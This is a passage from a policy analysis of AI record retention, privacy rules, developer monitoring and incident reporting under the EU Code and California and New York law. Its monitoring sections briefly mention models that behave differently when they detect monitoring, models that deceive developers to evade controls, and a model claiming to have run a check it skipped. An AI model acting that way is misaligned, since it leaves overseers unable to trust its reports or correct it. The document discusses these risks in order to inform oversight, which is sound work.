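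The phrase about the company's lifetime is the weak point, because a promise that ends with the company doesn't protect records in a bankruptcy, when they are most likely to disappear. The promise is also voluntary while the company exists.

Other developers have mostly made promises about access. OpenAI defines a "shutdown" model as one that no longer accepts requests through its standard API, which doesn't specify whether the weights still exist. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether the company preserves or permanently deletes the weights of models like GPT-4o. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Anthropic's steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs". Developers of open-weight models have less need to promise to keep the weights because other people usually have copies, although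 nobody is responsible for keeping copies of obscure models.

### The risk of theft

The main objection to keeping weights is that somebody might steal them. A thief could run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. Deleting the weights removes that danger permanently. Developers also have a reason to delete weights under the EU's Code, because they must protect unpublished weights for as long as they have them. A company that archives twenty old models has to protect all of them while earning nothing from them.

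State laws address the danger unevenly. New York's 2025 text counted theft or accidental release of the weights as a safety incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The current laws in California, New York and Illinois count it only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. All three require large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights". That presumably includes the weights of a retired hosted model, because the developer gave users access to the model without releasing its weights, but the wording could be clearer.

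The objection is strong against keeping old models on internet-connected servers, but much weaker against a sealed archive. A model in service has to sit unencrypted in the memory of many machines to answer customers' requests. An archived copy can stay encrypted and offline, with the key split between several people so that no single employee can open it. The developer is also already guarding newer models, which a thief would usually prefer. One well-kept archive copy probably adds only a small risk, which remains because somebody has to open the archive whenever investigators want to run a test.

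The objection is harder to answer for a company in decline. Security costs money every year, and a bankrupt developer may sell its servers or lose the staff who hold the keys. The fairest compromise would be to require developers to preserve the weights of only the most capable models, for as long as they must keep those models' test records, and to have a trusted outside body take over the archive if a developer fails. After that period, the developer could delete the weights. This would require less than Anthropic's open-ended promise, but a regulator could enforce it.

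### One model under every rule

The rules are easiest to compare by applying them to a single case. A large American developer that has signed the EU's Code places a hosted model with systemic risk on the market in the EU and the United States on 1 October 2026. A year later it releases an update and withdraws the original version everywhere. It retires the model on 1 October 2030, but a cloud platform keeps selling it under licence until 1 April 2031. On 1 June 2035, control software that the original version wrote in March 2027 causes a water-treatment plant to fail, and several people are badly hurt.

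The table gives the earliest date on which the developer could destroy each record. Where a cell has two dates joined by "or", the first applies if deployment ended when the developer retired the model, and the second applies if it ended when the last host did. New York's 2025 text, which is no longer law, and the medicines rule, which has never applied to AI, are included for comparison.

| Record and rule | Period starts | If the update is a version of the same model | If the update is a new model |
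|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation, EU Code | Placing on the market | 1 October 2036, both versions | Original: 1 October 2036. Update: 1 October 2037 |
| Description of evaluations and safeguards, EU Code; EU representative's copy of the file | Placing on the market | 1 October 2036, with no explicit rule for superseded text | Original: 1 October 2036. Update: 1 October 2037 |
| Incident file, EU Code | Incident or write-up, whichever is later | 1 June 2040 at the earliest | The same |
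| Test records, New York 2025 text | End of deployment | 1 October 2035 or 1 April 2036 | Original: 1 October 2032. Update: 1 October 2035 or 1 April 2036 |
| Safety protocol, New York 2025 text; audit reports, Illinois | End of deployment of "a frontier model" | 1 October 2035 or 1 April 2036; later if the developer's other models count | The same |
| Redacted parts of the 2026 report, California | Probably publication | 1 October 2031 | The same |
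| Redacted parts of a 2027 report, California, New York and Illinois | Probably publication | 1 October 2032 if the change is substantial; otherwise no report is due | 1 October 2032 |
| Safety data, on the medicines rule | End of authorisation (here, end of deployment) | 1 October 2040 or 1 April 2041 | Original: 1 October 2037. Update: 1 October 2040 or 1 April 2041 |
| Weights | No rule | Any time | Any time |

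An aviation-style rule sets no end date for the duty. Read strictly, the duty would end in April 2031, when nobody was running the model any more, because its purpose is to keep products safe while they are in use.

On the day of the accident, investigators can count on the EU documentation for another sixteen months. The redacted parts of the California report may have been gone for more than three years. The Illinois audit reports should still exist, but the first dates from 2028, after the original version had left the market. The detailed tests of the original version would be the most useful record, and New York's 2025 text would have preserved them for another four months if "deployed" is read narrowly, or ten if it is read broadly. A regulator that took until the following summer to trace the fault to the model would be too late on either reading. If the developer's own staff had used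 the updated model until October 2033, and the update counted as the same model, the developer would have had to keep the test records until October 2038.

Whether the update counts as a new model matters even more. Treating it as one helps investigators under the EU rule, because the newer file lasts a year longer. It hurts them under a deployment rule, because the original version's deployment then ends in October 2027 and the developer can delete its test records in October 2032, almost three years before the accident. The EU's Code would normally treat a fine-tuned update as a version of the same model. New York's 2025 text had no such rule, so the developer could have argued for whichever answer let it delete more. Legislators could fix this by starting the retention period for every version when the last version leaves the market.

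The weights of the original version would be the best evidence. Investigators could give that version the same request the plant's engineers made in 2027 and see how often it produced the same fault. But the developer could lawfully have deleted those weights on the day of the update.

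## The case for keeping and collecting less

Most people who want developers to keep fewer records are concerned about conversation logs, which they see as a threat to privacy. Companies also worry about theft and cost, and some critics doubt that anyone will ever need the old records.

### Storage limitation

Under the storage limitation rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may keep personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, for "no longer than is necessary" for its purpose. The regulation sets no fixed period, so the organisation has to decide what it needs the data for and how long that will take, and then delete the data or make it anonymous. A related rule, data minimisation, limits what it may collect. Britain's privacy regulator tells organisations not to collect personal data on the off-chance that it might be useful later,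 as some proposals to log everything in case of an accident would have them do.

Storage limitation hardly affects technical documentation. A description of a model's architecture and training may name a few employees, and the developer can remove the names without losing anything. It affects logs far more. A user who asks for advice about her husband's drinking reveals something about her own life and about his, though he never agreed to the company's terms. Removing her account name may not help much, because the text itself could identify them both.

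Incident files contain personal data when they describe a victim or quote a conversation. Weights are a harder case because a model can memorise pieces of its training data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A developer may therefore need a justification under the GDPR to archive such a model.

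People who favour logging can reply that catching dangerous misuse is a good purpose, and that the GDPR allows for legal duties and legal claims. That seems right for a conversation that a safety system has flagged, but it is much harder to justify keeping everybody's conversations for ten years because a few might matter later.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court can override a developer's deletion policy, as one did with OpenAI's in 2025. The New York Times and other news publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In January, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation" of the logs, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still had not told her whether it would. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*,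 then ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from that day on. The order applied even if the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, OpenAI's chief operating officer called the publishers' demand "sweeping and unnecessary" and said it broke with "long-standing privacy norms" (Lightcap, 2025). The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or API customers with agreements under which OpenAI stored nothing. The order therefore removed privacy protections from ordinary users but not from many large organisations. One user tried to join the case and compared the order to mass surveillance. Wang rejected his request, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected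 OpenAI's own objections in June.

The two sides eventually agreed to end the preservation order. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed web domains, wherever the users were. According to Lightcap, only a small, audited legal and security team can open the stored data.

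The dispute over other logs continued. The court made OpenAI hand over a de-identified sample of 20 million conversations. In March 2026, Wang ordered it to produce 88 million output logs, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The 88 million logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles.

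Privacy advocates can fairly conclude that a company can keep its promise to delete logs only until a court orders otherwise, and that it is safest not to create the logs at all. But the publishers also had a point that a company being sued should not be able to destroy relevant evidence on schedule, and Wang issued a blanket order only after OpenAI failed to answer her question about a narrower one.

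### How long developers keep conversations

When no court is involved, developers most commonly keep logs for 30 days. OpenAI normally keeps its API's abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and so does the French developer Mistral, according to ConductAtlas' *Data Retention for Le Chat Inputs and Outputs*, an entry in a policy tracker. Google keeps prompts and outputs from its Gemini API for 55 days. On its cloud platform, most Gemini prompts enter the abuse log only if a safety classifier flags them as suspicious, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company keeps no conversation content by default, except for its strongest models.

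Consumer chats are usually kept much longer, because people want to reread them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep a saved chat until the user deletes it and then take up to 30 days to erase it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* sets the same 30-day limit for chats that never enter the user's history. Google deletes chats automatically after 18 months unless the user picks another setting, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

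| Developer | Service | Ordinary conversations | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons |
| OpenAI | API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| Anthropic | Claude consumer apps | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats: up to 2 years. Training data, with permission: up to 5 years, de-identified |
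| Anthropic | Claude API | Not kept by default; 30 days for the strongest models | Flagged content: up to 2 years |
| Google | Gemini app | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user turns off saved activity | Chats read by human reviewers: up to 3 years |
| Google Cloud | Most Gemini models | No abuse log unless flagged | Flagged prompts: up to 90 days |

The exceptions matter more to an investigator than the defaults, because they apply to the conversations most likely to involve misuse. Some of them look odd. Anthropic keeps the safety scores of a flagged consumer chat for up to seven years but the chat for only two. In year six, a reviewer could see that the software had flagged a chat but could not check whether the flag was correct. When a Google user deletes a chat, any copy that a human reviewer has already seen remains, because Google has disconnected that copy from the user's account.

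### Customers who want nothing stored

Many businesses want the developer to keep nothing. Under a zero data retention agreement, the developer processes a request, returns the answer and stores neither. Developers grant these agreements selectively. Mistral AI, for example, requires customers to explain why they need one and does not offer the option for its chatbot, Le Chat. Even under these agreements, Anthropic may keep flagged content for two years, and OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from an individual customer for specific models by giving written notice.

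In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of storage on every platform that offers these models, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the rule overrode agreements customers already had. Anthropic's *Covered Models* justifies the rule on the grounds that some misuse shows up only across many requests. An attacker might split a job into fifty innocent-looking requests, and a filter that keeps no record of earlier requests will miss the pattern.

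Customers objected to the data retention requirement. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models, and Microsoft restricted its staff's use of them, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want to expose its secret questions.

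OpenAI took the customers' side, announcing a system that looks for patterns without showing its staff the conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's policy with Anthropic's the same day. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the content stays on servers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. Anthropic then announced a similar design in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Wells Fargo, one of the banks Anthropic consulted, was pleased that "our logs stay in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys".

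The CX Today headline is slightly overstated, because 30-day retention is still the default in Anthropic's policy. Eligible customers can have zero retention for their own internal applications, but only until the new system is ready.

The two companies now largely agree that someone has to store the conversations for a while, and that the customer can do it. This improves privacy, but it can make accidents harder to investigate, because investigators may have to request evidence from the same customer they suspect.

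### Files worth stealing

The best argument against detailed technical records is that some of their contents need to stay secret. Signatories of the Code must keep descriptions of a model's architecture, which would be useful to a competitor, and of its safeguards, which would be useful to an attacker because a filter is easier to get past if you know what it detects. Test transcripts can be even more sensitive, because a transcript that proves a model was dangerous may contain, for example, its useful answers about making a pathogen.

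AI developers have already failed to keep stored data secure. In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology from employees' discussions, although not from the systems where the company builds its models. In January 2025 researchers at the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret access keys.

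Still, both cases involved systems in daily use, and a retention rule does not require the developer to store ten-year-old files on such a system. The technical file can stay encrypted and offline, like archived weights, because hardly anyone needs to read it. Most of its commercial value also fades quickly, and a rival in 2032 will not learn much from the architecture of a 2026 model.

Dangerous biological or chemical information does not go out of date in the same way, so developers should treat transcripts that contain it differently. They could keep the questions, scores and graders' conclusions in the main file, and put the answers in the same secure storage as the model weights. Deleting the answers would be safer, but nobody could check whether the graders had been right.

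### What record keeping costs

Small companies complain that paperwork costs them nearly as much as it costs large ones, though they have far less revenue to pay for it. The European Commission largely accepts this. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to simplify the AI Act, says that compliance burdens smaller firms disproportionately. The proposal estimates savings of about €297 million to €433 million, but this covers the whole package, including changes to registration and staff training, so it doesn't show how much records cost.

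The study behind the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that documentation and record keeping would cost €4,390 for an average high-risk AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, or about 2.6%. The figure covers both writing and storing the documents. It applies to finished products and was calculated before the law existed. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for foundation models.

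Storing logs is cheap. A chatbot that handles a billion exchanges a day at five kilobytes each would produce five terabytes of logs a day, or 150 terabytes over 30 days. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing a 30-day log would cost about $3,000 a month. Ten years of logs would take up 18,250 terabytes and cost about $365,000 a month, which a company with that much traffic could afford. Images and long agent runs would raise the bill considerably. The larger expense is paying people to secure the logs, answer users' requests to see or delete their data, and search the archive when a court asks.

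Cost is a good argument against making a small developer run a large logging operation, but it hardly justifies letting the developer delete a technical file it has already written. The EU's heavier duties also apply only to models with systemic risk, and a company that can afford to train one can afford staff to keep its records.

### The Digital Omnibus and monitoring plans

The campaign for simpler rules changed one monitoring duty, though that duty doesn't apply to foundation models as such. Under Article 72 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must have a plan for monitoring their products after sale. The original Act required the Commission to write a binding template for the plan. The Commission proposed dropping the template to give companies "more flexibility".

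The adopted *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) removes the power to impose a binding template but keeps the plan. The plan is still part of the product's technical documentation, so the ten-year retention period for high-risk systems covers it. The Commission must publish guidance, including an optional template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for the first group of high-risk systems take effect.

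A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants will therefore have more freedom to lay out its plan. The company that trained the underlying model gains nothing from this change, because its duties come from the separate articles on general-purpose models and from the Code, if it has signed it.

The same law also lets the AI Office make companies keep more, by ordering an operator to "retain all data and documents deemed to be necessary" for checking compliance. This power applies to AI systems the office supervises directly, including many products built by the company that made the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. Such an order, like the New York one, can preserve only what still exists when it arrives. But it is limited to what the regulator needs, which the New York order was not, so it should not normally cover every user's deleted chats.

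### Old tests

Another objection is that nobody will trust the old files. AI testing changes quickly, and a test that looked demanding in 2026 may seem inadequate by 2030. Its questions may have leaked into the training data, or the testers may have missed a simple way to get better answers out of the model. A reassuring score from such a test is weak evidence that the model is safe.

This is a good reason to avoid relying on an old score, but not to delete it. After an accident, people want to know what the developer knew and whether it acted reasonably. A record of a weak test can help answer both questions, especially if it shows that an employee called the test weak at the time. The objection is also a reason to keep the test's questions and settings along with the score.

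The case for keeping less is stronger for conversation logs. Most conversations are about homework, recipes and spreadsheets, and investigators would have to search through billions of them to find the few that matter.

### Summaries, samples and sealed storage

None of these arguments justifies discarding technical documentation, which contains almost no personal data, costs little to store and can be kept in a safe. The same is mostly true of test records, if the developer secures the dangerous parts. Incident files should leave out names that investigators do not need. Preserved weights need a sealed archive, and possibly a justification under the GDPR. Logs are the only records that developers should normally delete, and developers can keep something useful from them in several ways.

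Summaries are the most private kind of record. A developer can note that 4% of conversations in March concerned medicine and then delete the conversations. The summary helps the developer plan tests, but the developer can't use it to find out why one patient received dangerous advice.

Pseudonymised samples keep the text but replace names and account numbers with codes. The GDPR still treats them as personal data for anyone who can reverse the codes, and the text itself can identify people. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches under numbers instead of names, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Samples are also nearly useless for investigating a single accident, though they are good for finding common faults. A developer that keeps a random 1% of conversations has a 1% chance of having the one that caused an accident. If the same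 fault occurs in *n* separate conversations, the chance of keeping at least one is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 63% for a hundred and 95% for three hundred.

Sealed storage keeps all records but restricts who can open them. It protects users from curious employees and, if done well, from thieves. However, it does not delete records when users ask for that, and a judge can order the company to open them. It makes most sense for a short period, or for conversations that somebody has already flagged.

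The best rule for logs is probably to delete them after about 30 days, keep flagged conversations for longer, and let a regulator or court order a narrow hold when something goes wrong. This rule would lose some important evidence. In the earlier example of the water-treatment plant, the engineers asked for their control software in March 2027, and the software failed in 2035. The request looked harmless, so no safety system would have flagged it, and the developer would have deleted the log by the end of April 2027. The plant could have kept its own copy with almost no effect on anyone's privacy, and it would be reasonable to require that for software that controls a water supply.

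## Monitoring by the developer

If a developer deletes its logs after 30 days, somebody must review them within that time to find misuse in them. For most hosted models, only the developer can do this. A business customer sees only its own conversations and a regulator normally sees none, but the developer can compare conversations from thousands of customers.

Scale helps developers find dangerous faults that are rare. Suppose a fault occurs in one conversation in 100,000. A team that runs 3,000 tests before release has a 97% chance of missing it. A law firm with 10,000 conversations a month will see it about once every ten months and probably dismiss it as chance. A developer with 100 million conversations a month will have about a thousand cases to study each month.

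The developer can also act on what it finds. It can ban an account within minutes, tighten a filter the same day, and retrain or withdraw the model if nothing else works. Anyone else would have to persuade or force the developer to do these things.

### The purposes of monitoring

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, monitoring has to show whether a model's risk is still acceptable and its risk report still up to date. Signatories also make their best efforts to collect information to forecast when one of their models will pass the next risk tier.

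Risk tiers are levels of danger that the signatory defines in advance, mainly by what a model can do. At least one must be a tier that the current model has not reached. A signatory might set a tier at the point where a model can break into a company's network without human help. If monitoring shows a customer's agent doing that, the earlier risk assessment no longer holds. The signatory has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and assess the risk again.

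CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, considers it critical that signatories define the tiers beforehand, so that they can't relax them when a launch is at stake. But signatories still choose the tiers themselves, so a company that sets lenient ones could monitor its model very carefully and rarely find an unacceptable risk.

Measure 3.5 covers a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects. A capability is something the model can do. Users might discover that a coding model can find unknown security holes, even though it never did so in testing. A propensity is something the model tends to do, such as claiming to have run a check that it skipped. An affordance is something the model's surroundings allow it to do. The same coding model becomes more dangerous when a customer connects it to the company's email and lets it send messages without approval. An effect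 is what happens as a result, such as more computer break-ins at small firms.

The chapter's appendix lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources of risk. It doesn't list effects, although harm to people is the reason for tracking everything else.

### Eleven methods

The measure lists eleven example methods, which produce quite different kinds of evidence. Signatories must take them into account but need not use them all.

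Four of them collect reports from people: user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, and regular meetings with affected groups. A patient who followed bad advice about a dose can tell the developer what happened next, which logs don't record. But the people who respond are not typical. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collected experts' views for the US standards institute, NIST. One expert expected most users to ignore automatic surveys, leaving mainly the unhappy ones to answer.

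Bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws), public leaderboards and support for academic research produce test results. These results are good evidence of what a model can do and how its safeguards fail, but they don't show how often those behaviours and failures occur in ordinary use. Signatories also give some independent evaluators free access to the model.

A developer can find public traces of its model's use by searching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media. It might find a forum thread that explains how to get past its filters, or malware with comments that look as if its model wrote them. It is often hard to tell which model produced the output, especially when the user has edited it.

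The remaining methods use information that the developer holds or can demand: inputs and outputs (analysed in ways that preserve privacy), records of breaches of the model's use restrictions, and features that outsiders can't inspect. One such feature is the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, which many developers hide from users. This information is the best evidence for finding rare misuse because it can cover every conversation on the developer's own service. If a signatory runs its own product on its model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, its monitoring has to include the model's behaviour in that product.

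### From a suspicious request to an incident

An invented case with real parallels shows how these methods fit together. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that the company banned after they used ChatGPT for help with phishing, which means tricking people into revealing passwords or other secrets.

On 1 March 2027, a developer's misuse classifier, which scores conversations for signs of abuse, flags 40 accounts. All of them were opened in the same week and use the same payment card. Their users have asked for emails in the style of a hospital's IT department and for a copy of the hospital's login page.

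A single flag would be very weak evidence. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of innocent conversations. In 10 million conversations, it would flag 950 of the 1,000 malicious ones and about 100,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Forty linked accounts with the same target are much stronger evidence, though they could still belong to a security firm that the hospital has hired to test its staff.

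The 40 accounts have held 6,000 conversations. Reviewers read the ones with the highest scores and another 300 chosen at random. If none of the 300 involves malware, the reviewers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the conversations do. Nearly 60 conversations could still involve malware, so the reviewers also search the whole set for a few words that suggest it.

The reviewers then work out what the users wanted, what the model gave them, which version they used and whether a safeguard failed. By 3 March they conclude that the activity is phishing. The developer bans the accounts and adds the pattern to its classifier.

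How to classify the case depends on what happened at the hospital, which the developer's logs would not show. If nobody there fell for the emails, the developer can treat it as ordinary misuse. If an employee gave away a password but the hospital locked the intruder out in time, it was a near miss. If the intruder shut down the hospital's systems and a patient died as a result, it was a serious incident.

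On 10 March, the hospital announces a break-in and publishes the email that started it. The developer finds the same email in its saved evidence. Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough to require a report, so the developer has until 15 March to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the attack also caused serious and irreversible disruption, and the hospital counts as critical infrastructure, the report is due on 12 March.

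A near miss would not need its own report, though it might lead the developer to update its risk report or appear later as background in a report on a serious incident. This is a pity, because near misses are usually more common than disasters, and regulators could learn from them before anyone is hurt.

### What an incident report contains

The developer should look for incidents beyond those its classifier flags. Under Measure 9.1, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, signatories also check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They tell users and downstream developers how to report problems to the signatories or to the authorities. In the hospital case, the press release connected the emails to the harm.

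The initial report covers seven points:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the material available that shows the model's part in it
- what the developer has done or plans to do
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do

The developer can leave gaps if it records that it doesn't yet have the information. It sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds a root cause analysis, with the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. It also covers related patterns from monitoring, including data on near misses.

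An incident counts as resolved once the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the risk. The developer therefore has a good deal of control over when the 60 days begin, although the updates every four weeks make a long delay hard to hide.

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The deadlines also come from the Code. The Act itself requires developers to report "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), so a developer that hasn't signed the Code has no fixed deadline. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) doesn't clarify this, because it covers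 high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models.

### Deadlines in the EU and the United States

The deadlines in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) already apply, and those in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Event | Deadline | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
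| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | The same |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determination that it happened, or facts that support a reasonable belief |
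| California and New York | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Discovery of the risk |

Developers have longer to report a death than a power cut or a network intrusion, probably because a grid failure or an intrusion may still be spreading, and a quick warning can protect others.

New York's general deadline is shorter than California's and harder to postpone. In California, a developer might argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until its investigation was complete. In New York, the 72 hours start as soon as the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, as Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes.

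However, the American rules cover far fewer events. In California, loss of control over a model and theft of its weights count as critical safety incidents only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A phishing campaign that people ran with a model's help would not qualify, even if it led to one patient's death.

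In California, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. This applies when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York has the same clause, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In the EU, such an episode would often be only a near miss.

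The state forms are short, covering the date, why the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Neither state requires a root cause analysis. The public will see less, because the reports are exempt from public-records requests and the states will publish only anonymised totals and related findings. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later.

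### What developers do now

Large developers already use automated classifiers to look for misuse. Anthropic combines "proactive detection systems" with user reports, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). It also has bug bounties and channels for reporting safety problems, listed in its overview of voluntary commitments (2026).

Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half, according to a later report by the company. In the first half of 2026, it reported 11.4 million bans (Anthropic, 2026), more than sixteen times as many as a year earlier.

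The sixteenfold increase is not a reliable measure of how much misuse rose. The company has more users and may have better classifiers, and one person can open many accounts. In August 2025, the page's description of the figures mentioned only breaches of the usage policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. By July 2026, it also mentioned breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries can use the product. A person who signs up from an unsupported country may have done nothing harmful with the model.

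Appeals are one way to look for wrongful bans. In the first half of 2025, users made 35,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed about 1,000 bans, or 3% of the number of appeals. This is weak evidence that most bans were correct, because Anthropic decides the appeals and many banned users probably don't appeal.

Anthropic has used hash matching to detect images of child abuse, comparing a digital fingerprint of each upload with a list of known images. It reported 613 pieces of content to the American clearinghouse for such material in the first half of 2025. It later added classifiers, which can also detect images that aren't on any list. Both checks run on Anthropic's own services, and Anthropic doesn't say that they also cover Claude on other companies' platforms.

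Developers study some cases more closely. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its staff matched these users' actions to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of how attackers operate. The longer version, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), questions the common assumption that the attackers with the most skill or the widest range of techniques are the most dangerous. If that assumption is wrong, reviewers who start with the most sophisticated requests may not be checking the most dangerous users first.

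The 832 accounts are only a subset of those Anthropic has banned. The company banned over 1,700 times as many in the second half of 2025 alone. The study is therefore useful for learning how attackers work, but not for estimating how common they are.

OpenAI has published reports on malicious use since early 2024. The February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, includes romance scams and several covert influence operations. These reports give other companies and the police something concrete to look for. But OpenAI chooses which cases to include, and successful detections can't show how many operations it missed.

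Developers also study ordinary use without having staff read every conversation. Anthropic's tool Clio has a model summarise conversations and sort them into groups for analysts to examine. Analysts might see that requests for hospital login pages have tripled in a week. However, Rao and colleagues quote Clio's creators as acknowledging that it cannot "definitively determine user intentions". A group of phishing emails could come from criminals or from people who train hospital staff to spot them. Stronger privacy protection also leaves analysts with less detail, so the tool is better at finding trends than at explaining a single case.

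Some findings go into periodic risk reports. Under the Code, developers of the most capable models normally send the AI Office an updated report every six months. Large developers in California must send the state a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. New York will require the same from January. Outsiders see little of this, because the Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their risk reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. CSET criticises that limit for reducing public scrutiny.

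### What NIST found

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sorted the results into six areas: whether a system still works as intended, whether the service is stable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. Their report, which NIST published in March 2026, surveys expert opinion, based partly on workshop notes, and doesn't measure how well anyone's monitoring works. The workshops and literature search took place before the final Code came out, but most of the difficulties the report describes are still familiar.

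One problem is that there is no agreed definition of an incident, and each incident database uses its own criteria. If one developer reports 50 incidents and another reports 500, the second may have a more dangerous model, more users, or a broader definition. Experts at the workshops were also unsure what to do when monitoring reveals something unusual.

After release, developers also lack correct answers to check most of a model's output against. Testers know the right answers to the questions they set, but nobody has marked the millions of answers a model gives in real use. A developer may notice that its model's tax advice changed in May but not know whether it got better or worse. Paying experts to mark a sample would help, though the right answers to some questions emerge only months later.

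Logs can also be scattered across companies. An agent that books a business trip might use a model from one company, a search tool from another and a payment service from a third, and each may keep its own records. If the agent books the wrong flight, someone has to combine the records to tell which part failed.

The experts also complained about the cost, particularly for long agent tasks and for human review. A large company could probably afford to have people read a sample of ordinary chats. If it handles 100 million conversations a month and each reviewer reads 200 per working day, reading 0.1% of them would take about 24 full-time reviewers. Reviewing agent runs that last for hours would take many more people, or another model to do most of the reading.

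The most worrying difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it detects monitoring, a possibility raised in several of the papers in the review. A clean monitoring record could therefore mean either that the model is safe or that it detected the monitoring. Reading the model's chain of thought can help to tell the difference, but Rao and colleagues cite researchers who think the best way to do this is still unclear.

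### What the developer cannot see

A developer sees what people ask for but rarely what they do with the answer. In the hospital case, the developer had all the emails on 3 March but learned of the break-in a week later, from the news. If the hospital had not disclosed the break-in, the developer would have recorded the case as ordinary misuse.

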